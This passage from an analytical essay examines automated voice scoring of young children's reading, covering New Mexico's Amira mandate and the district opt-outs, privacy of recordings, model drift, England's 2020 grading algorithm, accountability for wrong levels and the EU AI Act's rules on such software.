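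A reading level that is too low is the equivalent of a harsh mark, and an English learner gets one if software counts an accent as misreading. If teachers treat reading levels as the Greek teachers treated marks, they will be slowest to correct this error, which is the one that most worries critics of voice scoring. In Maya's case, the software made the opposite error and credited her with an extra word. The Greek teachers corrected generous scores equally well regardless of who had supposedly given them, but they had a list of the right and wrong answers, whereas Maya's teacher has a report that shows "hill" as correct.

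A single exercise in an online survey also differs from a year with the same class. Teachers who use a program every week might learn where it goes wrong, or they might stop checking it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes experts in safety-critical work who performed worse when an AI gave them bad predictions, so experienced people can still be misled.

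### Explanations, confidence and judging first

A program could explain its score, for example by marking the misread words. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that AI explanations improved people's decisions about tutoring under some conditions, particularly for novices. But some people still relied on the AI too much and others too little, and reading the explanations took time. The paper cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. A button that plays the child's attempt at a word makes a reading score easier to check than a general description of the child's fluency does.

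Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't by itself make their decisions more accurate. A reading program's confidence scores also have to be right, because a high score for a word wrongly transcribed as "hill" would discourage the teacher from checking it.

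Two registered experiments are designed to test how AI affects teachers' marking. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* will give teachers no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with reasons, and some of the AI grades will be deliberately wrong. *Teacher Biases and AI* has teachers mark a pupil's script with or without AI, to test whether the AI widens or narrows any gap in marks linked to the pupil's name. The same designs would work with recordings of children reading.

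Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting, which found that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias. But a teacher given only a general warning still wouldn't know which of 25 levels is wrong.

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends holding back the AI's decision until the end, so that it can't anchor the person's judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two similar ones on decisions about healthier meals. Some people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Across the three designs, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation. They tended to dislike the designs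 that worked best.

Judging first can also make people stubborn. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answers. The least confident adopted the AI's answer 82 percent of the time and the most confident 36 percent. That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but a teacher who is confidently wrong about a quiet child may dismiss a correct warning. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment and did not compare these people with others who saw the AI's answer from the start.

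Writing down an estimate before opening the report also keeps the teacher's second opinion independent, and therefore useful, but it takes time. At three minutes a child, about what the German teachers spent on their questionnaires, a class of 25 would take an hour and a quarter. A school could ask for estimates only for children near the cut-off, but teachers would then know from the request roughly what the software had found. Adding a few children chosen at random would hide which children were near the cut-off, and also show how often the teacher and the software disagree about children nobody was worried about.

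## What happened where schools required, restricted or withdrew automated judgement

A school system that requires automated judgement applies it to every child, including those whose parents would have refused, whereas an experiment on wrong suggestions covers a few decisions by volunteers. New Mexico required a voice-scored reading test in 2025 and began letting districts opt out a year later. New York City has restricted AI in its schools more broadly, and England dropped a statistical model four days after it had set older pupils' exam grades. None of these was a trial with a comparison group.

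### How New Mexico came to require the test

Amira reached New Mexico through Amira Learning's merger in the summer of 2024 with Istation, whose software schools there already used to test young children. Padilla (2025), the state's secretary of public education, told districts in a memo, *School Year 2025–2026 Assessment & Accountability Program Requirements*, that the existing test would now use Amira's voice recognition. Padilla called this an enhancement and promised more precise measurement of oral reading fluency, automatic error detection and immediate feedback. The new version added tasks including reading aloud, breaking words into sounds and retelling a story, and was supposed to take about 20 minutes or less.

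From the start of the 2025–26 school year, every public school pupil in kindergarten, first grade and second grade had to take the test at the beginning, middle and end of the year. Children who scored below proficiency had to be tested every month. Padilla's reason was that too few children in the state were proficient, and that monthly results would let teachers find gaps early. The state paid for the test and gave parents no right to opt out.

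The results soon served several purposes. *Longitudinal Student Assessment Results* (Vásquez, 2025) lists Amira as the state's year-end assessment for these grades. Amira's role also seems to have grown in dyslexia screening, which state law requires for all first-graders. Padilla's memo approved Amira for screening only in Spanish, and two other screeners for English. A year later, *AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a brief for the legislature's education committee, listed Amira as an approved screener in both languages. Government Technology's *New Mexico Education Committee Recommends AI Oversight Body* reports that the state also recommends 30 minutes a week of Amira's tutoring for children who need extra help.

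The state made the test compulsory before it had rules for judging such software. Padilla sent the memo in April 2025, the education department published optional guidance on AI in May, and a legislative working group on AI met in June and July. Ortiz found it unclear how the department had vetted Amira or whom it had consulted, and noted that the state still had no formal process for evaluating AI tools in schools. The voice scoring arrived as an update to an existing test, so there was no obvious moment when anyone had to compare it with the alternatives.

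### Complaints about wrong scores

By May 2026, some teachers and other staff had told the *Albuquerque Journal* that Amira's scores did not match what their pupils could do, especially when a child had a foreign accent or a speech disorder. The article, which *Government Technology* reprinted, contrasts these accounts with state and company figures showing that Amira scores as accurately as people do.

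Both could be true, since Amira Learning's published comparisons don't report separate results for children with speech disorders. But its *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual* for 2026–27 promises accuracy and fairness for pupils with varying accents, English learners and pupils with disabilities.

Teachers' complaints are weak evidence of how often the software is wrong. Teachers and reading tests often disagree about individual children, so even a very good test would surprise a teacher several times in each class. Nobody compared the number of complaints with the number of tests, or had someone else listen to the disputed recordings. But the complaints about accents and speech disorders deserve more weight than complaints that a score was surprising, because speech recognition is known to be less accurate for these children. They give the state a good reason to check those children's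 scores first.

Some supporters think the new test has already reduced mistakes. *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an opinion article by former Google executive Casap, cites figures that the state gave legislators in July 2026. Amira flagged 16.7 percent of first-graders as showing signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates, while the previous computer-based screener had flagged 45 percent. Casap concludes that nearly half the state's six-year-olds had been wrongly labelled, often because English was not their first language.

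The old rate was probably too high, but we can't tell from the new rate alone whether Amira flags the right children. Suppose 15 in every 100 children have dyslexia. A screener that flags 45 must wrongly flag at least 30, but it might miss only one child who has dyslexia. A new screener that flags 17 might find nine of the 15, wrongly flag eight and miss six. Flagging every sixth child on the register would also match the national estimate. To check whether Amira flags the right children, the state would need full assessments of some children whom Amira flagged and some whom it did not.

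The earlier figure may also cover a different group of children. Padilla's memo let schools choose among four first-grade screeners, so the schools using any one of them may not have represented the whole state.

### Complaints about recordings

Parents objected mainly to what happened to the recordings. Under the terms Ortiz describes, the company could store children's audio, without their names, for as long as the state contract lasted, though a district could ask for it to be erased. Perez, in *Santa Fe Schools Pause State-Required Amira Reading Software Over Privacy Concerns*, adds that Amira's privacy policy lets the company use pupils' information to analyse and improve its services. Many parents took this to mean that a compulsory test was supplying a company with training material.

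Sally DeRadke, whose child was about to enter second grade in Albuquerque, told the *Albuquerque Journal* that the company had collected the child's "biometric data" for a year without her knowledge or consent. DeRadke still wanted the school to test her child for delays and learning difficulties, but without an AI tool. Robbins (2026) reports her comments in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*.

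Whether a recording counts as biometric data depends partly on what someone does with it. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that software can use to recognise a person by voice. In *Amira Data Privacy*, an information sheet for families hosted by Idaho's education department, Amira Learning promises that it never makes voiceprints from children's recordings. But anyone who obtained the recordings could make voiceprints later, and a child's voice, unlike a password, can't be replaced.

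These objections would stand even if every score were correct, and a company that deleted every recording within a minute could still mark an English learner's accent as misreading. The two kinds of complaint need different remedies. In the summer of 2026, New Mexico acted mainly on the first.

### The refusals of summer 2026

Santa Fe's superintendent, Christine Griffin, announced on 30 July that the district would stop using Amira until the state gave it guidance on privacy. If none came by 14 August, a week into the school year, Santa Fe would use i-Ready, a computer test that doesn't record children's voices. On 31 July, Jennifer Guy, the superintendent in Los Alamos, wrote to Padilla to ask where the recordings were, who could hear them and whether the company used them to train its software. She also raised concerns about accuracy. Los Alamos would use DIBELS, with a teacher listening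 and marking.

Los Alamos dropped Amira and gave the scoring back to teachers, while Santa Fe planned to replace Amira with another automated test. Santa Fe's plan would address the objection to recording, but a computer would still set the reading level. A silent test avoids misjudging accents, but it also provides no direct evidence of how a child reads aloud.

Within days the state education department gave way, telling districts on 4 August that they could give a paper version of the test or apply for a waiver to use a different one. Romero (2026), in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*, reports that 18 of the 89 districts and 100 charter schools had chosen alternatives by 1 September, including Santa Fe, Farmington and Roswell. That is about one in ten, but the count doesn't show what share of children stopped using Amira, since a charter school may have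 a hundred pupils and a district many thousands.

The paper version suits a parent like DeRadke, but someone has to give it to each child individually. At 20 minutes a child, testing a class of 25 takes more than eight hours, three times a year. Monthly tests for children below proficiency would add to that. If a district chooses the paper version without paying for those hours, the marking may be rushed.

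### Albuquerque keeps the software

Albuquerque, the state's largest district, kept using Amira, and had gone further than the state required. Jones, a reporter for the Albuquerque newspaper *The Paper*, describes weekly recorded sessions for third-graders and for four-year-olds in pre-kindergarten. On 19 August campaigners gave the school board a petition with nearly 800 signatures to halt the program. They objected to collecting children's voices, to possible bias against children who were not native English speakers, and to an opt-out form that did not mention AI.

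A few days later, the district told parents that the company had deleted all its recordings from the previous school year and earlier, and had supplied a certificate confirming this. Future test recordings would be deleted within 48 hours. KUNM's *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (2026) reports that the district would also scale back voice recording, although Jones wrote that it was increasing its commitment to the weekly sessions.

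The district had reasons to want to keep the program. Randy Mahlerwein, its deputy superintendent, pointed to reading results at the end of May 2026, when 34 percent of first-graders and 39 percent of second-graders were proficient, the highest rates since at least 2021. But the test was new that year, and proficiency rates rose across New Mexico with the change. The children had also practised each week with software from the company that tested them, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with reading to a computer. A test that another company wrote and scored would give stronger evidence that Albuquerque's children were reading better.

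Las Cruces, another district that had used Amira, also had its old recordings deleted. Willis (2026) reports in *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s future* that the argument there had shifted from privacy, and board members and parents were questioning whether the test was reliable and whether the state would keep it.

### The legislators' letter and the replies

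In late August, 35 legislators from both parties wrote to Padilla. They said that Amira had collected thousands of recordings without many parents' knowledge, and that schools should normally get parents' consent before collecting any data from children. They also asked how anyone would know if the software's scoring changed after it had learned from children's voices.

Mark Angel, Amira Learning's chief executive, replied on 28 August that the company would never sell pupils' data or "use recordings of New Mexico students to build products for anyone else", according to Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026). This wording does not rule out using the recordings to improve the product that New Mexico itself uses. Reason also cites a local television report that the company had deleted the previous year's recordings and would delete new ones every month unless a district asked for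 something different.

The education department's spokesperson, Janelle Taylor García, told Romero that districts could have recordings deleted daily, weekly or at the end of the year, or not save them at all. Taylor García also objected to grouping Amira's test with chatbots, saying it doesn't hold conversations, generate content or "make instructional decisions".

That is a fair description of the software, which makes no decisions itself, but the state's rules attach consequences to its scores. A child whom Amira places below proficiency must take the test every month, and no teacher has to agree first. The decision is small, and the extra tests may help the child. But because Padilla's memo made it automatic, a scoring mistake can affect a child.

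### Model drift

Model drift is a change in a model's performance over time. Engineers often use the term when the model stays the same but its surroundings change, for example because schools buy cheaper headsets or enrol more children who are new to English. The legislators were worried instead that the company would train the model on new recordings and the updated version would score children differently. The result is similar for a school, because the same reading could earn one score in September and another in January.

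*Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026) reports that the company disputed the concern. There is no public evidence that Amira's scoring has drifted in New Mexico, but even a small change would matter. If an update made the software slightly stricter and lowered every second-grader's score by two words correct per minute, roughly 1.7 percent of them would drop below the mid-year DIBELS cut-off for intensive support. In a state with 20,000 second-graders, that is about 340 children whose reading had not changed.

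Monthly tests are even more sensitive. A typical second-grader gains about six words a month, so an update that lowered scores by two words would hide a third of that gain, and one that raised them by two would make ineffective extra lessons look useful. No teacher could see a two-word shift in a single class, because the ordinary error in a one-minute score is about five times as large. The shift would still affect the results for a whole state, where the ordinary errors average out.

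Angel's promise about New Mexico's recordings would not prevent drift, since training on children's voices from any other state could change the scoring just as much. Deleting recordings would not prevent it either. The company could guard against drift more directly by keeping a fixed set of recordings that trained people have already marked, and having each new version score them before any school uses it. The state could then see how far the average score had moved and whether the software was catching fewer misread words, with separate figures for English learners. It could also require the company to hold updates until summer, so that the same version scored all three tests in a school year.

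### Deleting the evidence

Privacy and accuracy conflict here, because a teacher trying to correct a wrong score would need the same recording that worries a parent.

| Change | Effect on privacy | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete recordings within 48 hours | Less for anyone to leak or reuse | Little time to replay a disputed reading |
| Save no recordings | Nothing left to leak or reuse | Nobody can check the software's marking |
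| Give the paper version | No recording | An adult's mistakes replace the software's |
| Switch to a silent computer test | No recording | No errors over accents, but no evidence of reading aloud |
| Require parents' consent | Families can refuse | No change for the children who are still recorded |

The company's review, a safeguard for doubtful tests, can take three working days. If a child in Albuquerque takes the test on a Friday, the review could finish on Wednesday, when the recording should already be gone. The company may have sped up its review for districts with short limits on keeping recordings. If not, the new rule removes some recordings before the company can review them.

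Casap grew up in New York with a mother from Argentina and learned English at school. Casap writes that teachers there sorted such children by gut feeling and left no record that could be audited. This is one of the better arguments for scoring software, and it has some support from studies showing that teachers rate some groups below others with equal scores. But the argument depends on districts keeping the recordings. Once a district deletes the audio, a family that disputes a level has only a transcript and a score, both produced by the same software.

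The deletions may also have ruled out the simplest test of the claim that Amira treats English learners fairly, which was asking trained listeners to mark a sample of the 2025–26 recordings. If the company has deleted all of them, a study will need new recordings.

A state could reduce the conflict by keeping a small sample of recordings for checking, with parents' consent, and quickly deleting the rest. But the sample might not represent the children who most need the checks. Stephanie Telles, an Albuquerque city councillor and parent, has warned that outside companies holding recordings could get around local rules that protect immigrant families. If these families refuse consent more often, the sample will contain too few of the English learners whose scores are in doubt. Researchers would have to compare the families who agreed with those who refused, and perhaps recruit more families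 through people those families trust.

### A new contract and a draft rule

By September the education department was inviting proposals for future literacy and mathematics tests. Taylor García said it would judge them on technical quality, usefulness for teaching, privacy, security and the needs of the state's schools. This lets New Mexico compare products, a step it seems to have skipped in 2025. It could ask each company what share of misread words its software catches, and how many children near the cut-off would change category if a person marked the same recording.

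The department has also drafted a privacy rule. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, reported on 2 November that the rule would let companies use pupils' data for some kinds of AI training and would not apply to existing contracts. The department says Amira's recordings are not biometric voiceprints.

The rule excludes existing contracts, so it would not by itself change the agreement that started the dispute. A contract signed after the rule takes effect would presumably have to follow it. The state's description of the recordings addresses only part of the parents' complaint, since many objected to the training as well as to the possibility that someone could identify their children. A privacy rule, however strict, would not resolve the complaints teachers had in May about accents and speech disorders.

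### New York City's pause

In September 2026, New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States, announced a one-year pause on generative AI for about 600,000 pupils, from programmes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. It also barred teachers from using AI to grade pupils' work, but allowed computer-based assessments to continue. Days later, Los Angeles removed generative AI from the devices it gives to pupils.

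Casap interprets both policies as aimed at chatbots and similar tools, and says Amira is not one because it listens to a child and marks where the child stumbles. New York's continued use of computer-based assessments supports this interpretation. But neither Casap's opinion nor that general permission is a city ruling on tests that score speech, so a school there would need an answer about the particular product.

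The line is hard to draw by type of technology. A silent adaptive test contains no generative AI, yet it can determine which group a child joins. Whisper generates its transcript one piece at a time, much as a chatbot generates an answer, though it isn't a chatbot. A system that uses a language model to rate a recording would use generative AI even if the child never saw any text the model wrote. The same company may also sell both a test that only processes a child's speech and a tutor that replies to it.

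The ban on grading has a similar problem. A reading level is not formally a grade, so software could presumably still assign reading levels. But where a school bases its reading grade mainly on the level, a teacher who is not allowed to use AI to mark a book report could still copy an automated level onto the report card. A rule that named the decision, such as a report-card grade or a place in extra lessons, would be harder to get around in this way than one that names a type of software.

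New York's policy is relevant mainly because it treats grading as a judgement teachers should keep, while leaving in place tests that may shape that judgement. It can't show whether teachers or software judge reading better, since the city did not adopt it to compare them. It also came too late in the year for any results.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England's case involved older pupils and a formula, without machine learning or speech recognition. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A-levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which decide many university places. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have got, then ranked all the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the estimates to be generous, so it used a statistical model to keep the results in line with earlier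 years.

For a large class, the model started from the grades that the school's pupils had earned in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than the previous pupils had. Then it assigned the grades in the order the teacher had ranked the pupils. Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking history, and the adjusted grades are 10 percent A*, the top grade, and 20 percent A. The first two pupils on the teacher's list get an A* and the next four get an A. The seventh gets a B, even if the teacher gave that pupil an A and had good essays to support it.

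In a large class, a pupil's result depended on the teacher's ranking and hardly at all on the grade the teacher had given that pupil. A brilliant pupil could lose a grade because pupils at the same school had done poorly in earlier years.

Small classes needed different treatment because their past results varied too much. If a quarter of a school's pupils tend to get an A and four take the subject each year, three years provide only 12 results, and the typical error in the estimated share of As is about 12.5 percentage points. With 30 pupils a year, it is about 4.6 points. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades in classes of about five or fewer, and combined them with the statistical method in classes of up to about 15.

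Teachers' grades were generous on average, so pupils in small classes kept an advantage that the model took away from pupils in larger classes. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points that year, compared with 2 points in comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. The designers had treated each class size in a defensible way but had not prevented the combination from unfairly favouring private schools.

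Ofqual published the results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7 percent unchanged and raised 2.2 percent. Pupils lost university places and protested outside the education ministry. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual withdrew the model's results and gave each pupil the teacher's grade, unless the model's was higher. After the change, about 38 percent of A-level grades were A or A*, up from about 25 percent the year before. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told members of Parliament that the basic mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the method.

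The 39.1 percent figure measures how often the formula disagreed with teachers, and it would be an error rate only if every teacher had been right. Nobody can find out how often the formula or the teachers were wrong, because the pupils never sat the exams. The formula may have been closer than the teachers, on average, to the results pupils would have got, and still have seriously harmed some pupils.

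A wrong reading level is easier to correct than the English pupils' grades were. If software and a teacher disagree about Maya, someone can listen to her read another story next week. The English pupils had no second exam before universities filled their places, and the model could not take account of what a teacher knew about an individual pupil. These differences are a reason to worry less about automated scoring of reading, provided the school does listen again.

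### Using later results to check the scores

Public disputes can reveal faults that designers did not look for. Few people choosing a reading test in 2025 would have asked whether a review could finish before a deletion deadline, and Ofqual's treatment of small classes looked reasonable until the results came out. Disputes also show what families will accept and whether officials have a procedure ready when they object. But the number of districts that leave a test depends on how well parents organise, how much local newspapers report and how easy the state makes it to leave, all of which can vary without any change in the scoring.

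New Mexico will soon have better evidence of how accurate Amira's test is. The children who took it as second-graders in 2025–26 will take the state's own reading test at the end of third grade, in spring 2027. The state could then count how many of the children who struggled had been flagged by Amira a year earlier, and how many of the flagged children did well. It could count English learners and children with speech disorders separately. This would require only the old scores, not the deleted recordings.

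Two problems would remain. A child whom Amira correctly flagged may have done well because of good extra lessons, which would make the flag look false. To account for this, the state would need to record who got help and compare children just above and just below the cut-off. The second problem is that the districts that left Amira in 2026 chose to leave, so their pupils may differ from those elsewhere in ways that affect reading. Giving both tests to the same children would avoid this.

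## Who can explain, challenge and answer for a reading level

Even a test that predicts third-grade results well will give some children the wrong level. Their parents will want to know why and what the school can do about it. Whether they get a useful answer depends on who set the level and what records the school kept.

### A parent disputes a low level

In January, Diego, a hypothetical second-grader who speaks Spanish at home, reads 66 words aloud in one minute. The software marks 12 of them wrong, and his score of 54 words correct per minute puts him in the DIBELS category for intensive support. He will miss part of his science lessons for extra phonics. His mother hears him read every evening and thinks the level is too low.

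Suppose she is right that seven of the 12 "errors" are words Diego read correctly in his usual accent. A careful listener would give him 61, which is in the middle category. His mother's options depend on how the school sets levels.

| | Teacher sets the level by listening | Software sets it and the teacher can override it | Software sets it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she can see | The teacher's marked copy of the text | The marked words, and the recording if the school still has it | The score and category, and perhaps the marked words |
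| Who can give reasons | The teacher | The teacher for the decision, the company for the scoring | The company |
| What can change that week | The teacher can hear Diego again and change the level | The teacher can replay the minute and change the score | Diego can take another test with the same software |
| What may stay wrong | A mistake in the first marking, which nobody can replay | The way the software treats his accent next month | The level itself |

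A teacher who sets the level can respond fastest. But if the teacher also mistakes Diego's accent for misreading, the teacher will repeat the error on a second hearing, and his mother will have no recording to prove it. She would need to ask for someone else to hear him read.

A teacher who can override the software can raise Diego's 54 to 61 but can't change how the software scores his accent. If Diego takes the test every month, the teacher has to catch the same error each time. If the software decides alone, a retest might remove the effect of a bad morning but would penalise his accent again.

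The corrected score is uncertain too. Its standard error is 10 words, so based on this reading alone, Diego's true score has about a 40 percent chance of being below the cut-off. Listening to him read two more stories would reduce the standard error to about 6 words, and would probably help his mother more than a long argument about the recording.

### Reasons and recordings

People who want teachers to keep the judgement often point out that a teacher can give reasons. Diego's teacher might say that he reads most words correctly but could not explain why the boy in the story ran away. His mother could reply that he may have understood the story and been able to explain it in Spanish. A report of marked words gives her nothing similar to discuss, because it shows how he read the words but not what he needs to learn.

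However, the reasons people give for a decision aren't always the ones that led to it. In Schmitterer and Brod's German study, teachers said they relied mainly on reading skills, but their decisions about extra help agreed most closely with the children's spelling. A teacher who expects less of children from a certain group is unlikely to mention it, and may not know it. A recording lets another person check the marking without relying on anyone's account of it.

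That reply is strong on the marking of words but weak on the decision that follows, because no recording can show whether Diego should miss science. The benefit also comes from the recording, not the automated scoring. A teacher could use a phone to record Diego reading during a running record, which would give his mother both the reasons and the evidence, though she might object to the recording, as parents in New Mexico did.

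### What teachers learn by listening

A teacher who marks Diego's reading also notices that he rereads a sentence when it makes no sense and speeds up when he likes the story. If software does all the marking, the teacher may miss these things and, over the years, lose some skill in judging children's reading.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. No study seems to have measured teachers' judgement of reading before and after their school adopted scoring software.

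Part of a teacher's skill is knowing what makes a text hard for particular readers. In *Evaluating text suitability for EAP reading assessment*, Unaldi and Ateş (2025) compared the judgements of expert teachers of academic English with the results from Lexile, ChatGPT and another automated tool. The teachers found a text easier when its vocabulary was familiar or fitted the topic, even if the words were technically complex, but the tools often did not account for this. Teachers and tools agreed most on straightforward texts and differed on abstract, specialised or unusually written ones. The study concerned texts for tests of academic English, but a primary teacher makes a similar judgement when assessing a passage about harvests for a class that has just visited a farm.

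Supporters of software reply that marking takes time from teaching, since three rounds of individual testing can take a teacher 25 hours a year. If the teacher spends the saved hours reading with children, the software may even increase how much the teacher hears them read, but the teacher will hear less if the school fills that time with other duties.

A school could keep teachers' skill in use by having them mark five children by ear in each round of testing, before they see the software's scores. This would take a teacher at most an hour and forty minutes, and would also provide independent scores for checking the software. A school that relies on teachers to override the software needs some practice of this sort, because a teacher who can no longer judge reading by ear has little basis for changing a score.

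### Who answers for a mistake

Diego's mother will take her complaint to his teacher, whom she knows and who can move him to another group the next day. Defenders of teachers' judgement value this because, they argue, a decision about a child should belong to a person who has to face the family.

But a teacher who can't see how the software produced a score can answer for it only in name. Diego's teacher can apologise and change his group, but can't explain why the software rejected his pronunciation or prevent it from happening again. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A teacher with ten minutes to approve 25 levels is close to that position.

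It makes more sense to assign responsibility by cause. The company should answer for scoring an accent as misreading, and the school for a broken headset or a wrong grade in the child's file. The district should answer for any rule that sends every child who scores below 59 to extra lessons without review. A contract could require the company to investigate a disputed score within a set time and to report how many other children the same fault affected. Without such terms, the company can say its software only produces scores, the teacher can say the score came from the software, and Diego's mother may find no one who will take responsibility for it.

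Teachers' judgements aren't always checked more carefully than an AI's. Schools rarely have a second person mark a running record, so a child can spend a year in the wrong group without anyone finding out. A teacher is easier to question than a company, but someone has to notice a possible mistake first.

### Shared and scattered errors

If a state uses one program, a scoring fault could produce the same wrong result everywhere, whereas teachers' mistakes vary from one teacher to another. Ortiz counts thirteen states besides New Mexico that have contracts with Amira Learning, so a fault in its scoring could affect children in many states at once.

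Suppose the software takes three words off the score of every child with a certain accent. Suppose teachers also misjudge these children by about three words, but some score them too high and others too low. In any one year, the typical child is no better off with a teacher. Over six years with six teachers, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the child's average score falls to about 1.2 words, while the software's error stays at three. A family that changes schools for a fresh opinion may find the same software there.

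The reply is that someone can find a shared error and fix it for everyone. Suppose the software's score for a single reading typically differs from a careful listener's by seven words in either direction, on top of the three-word penalty. With 200 recordings of children who have the accent, researchers could measure the average difference to within about half a word, so the penalty would be obvious. A teacher with four such children could measure the average difference in their own scoring only to within 3.5 words, too imprecise to reveal a three-word bias. Even if the teacher found and corrected the bias, only that teacher's pupils would benefit.

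Teachers' errors are also less random than the argument assumes. In Campbell's English study, teachers tended to rate poorer children and Black Caribbean children lower than other children with the same scores. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out from one year to the next, and no update can remove them from every classroom.

A single program has the advantage only if someone looks for its errors. Otherwise, a state that uses one risks repeating the same error across schools without getting the main benefit.

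### How the EU classifies reading software

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a category of "high-risk" AI systems. Schools may use these systems, but the companies that provide them and the organisations that deploy them have extra duties. In education, the category includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education a person should receive, or assign people to schools and courses.

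The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply these categories to examples. Classification depends on the software's intended use, so similar programs can be classified differently.

| Intended use | Under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Gives feedback on reading that only the learner uses | Not high-risk |
| Adjusts the difficulty of material during lessons | Not high-risk |
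| Produces reports that a teacher uses to decide end-of-term grades | High-risk |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for a new pupil | High-risk |
| Recommends a special education placement or the amount of support | High-risk |

The Commission separates formative evaluation, which helps a pupil learn during a course, from summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a unit. Only software that contributes to summative evaluation counts as evaluating learning outcomes, so software that chooses Diego's next book would not count. But the Commission's examples of software that assesses the appropriate level of education include software that recommends extra reading and writing support for a student with dyslexia. By that reasoning, software that puts Diego on the list for extra phonics is probably high-risk. Software that moves him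 to another table in the same classroom is harder to classify.

The distinction may not survive a legal challenge. The Act covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which sounds much like formative evaluation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

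The Commission accepts that teachers make the final decision about a pupil's level, but it still classifies the software they use as high-risk because a poor system could misclassify pupils and harm their chances.

The Act exempts systems that only do a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment, improve work a person has already finished, or look for patterns in past decisions. A tool that checked the levels teachers assign for sudden inconsistencies might qualify. But Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the relevant article, shows that none of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating something about a person from their personal data, and a reading test does that by design. A company that claims an exemption must document its reasons before it sells the product, register the system, and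 show the documents to regulators who ask.

Schools could also take on a company's duties by accident. If a school uses a practice program's scores for report cards, it may have changed the program's purpose to a high-risk one, and the school may then legally count as the provider. The original company normally has to help with documents and technical access, but under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

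### Oversight, explanation and the new dates

A provider of high-risk software must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its results and override them. The Act specifically requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. A school must assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell people when it uses the software in decisions about them. These requirements would rule out giving a teacher 25 levels to approve with no means of checking them.

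Under Article 86, a person can ask the school to explain clearly what part the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. This applies only if the decision affects the person significantly, in a way they think harms their health, safety or basic rights. Diego's mother would have a better case over a special education placement than over a few weeks of phonics. The school must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them, but the logs don't have to include the recording.

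These rules were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for educational and other stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change Article 86, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining these don't apply until December 2027, so families probably can't rely on it before then.

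Software already on the market by that date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A private school could therefore keep using an unchanged test indefinitely without the duties applying, while a state school that counts as a public authority would have until 2030 to comply.

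Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. It covers how a company manages quality.

Public bodies will also have to assess how high-risk systems could affect people's rights before using them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is inviting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. A useful assessment of a reading test would cover what happens to a child whose accent the software misinterprets, and identify who has time to listen again.

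The 2026 amendments also allow companies and schools to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, if they strictly need it to find and correct bias. This could make the missing comparison for children with speech disorders possible. But they may not pass that data to anyone else, which could make an independent check harder. The amendments also require schools to help their staff understand AI, but don't guarantee that any teacher reaches a particular level of understanding.

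The Act already bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, which leaves people to judge how a child feels. A teacher who sees that Diego was too embarrassed to read properly can discount the result, but a test is not allowed to infer embarrassment from his voice.

### Decisions made only by software in Europe and Britain

EU data protection law gives families some rights, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for explicit consent, contracts, and decisions that national law authorises with safeguards. According to the GDPR's introduction, such decisions should not concern children, but that passage isn't binding by itself.

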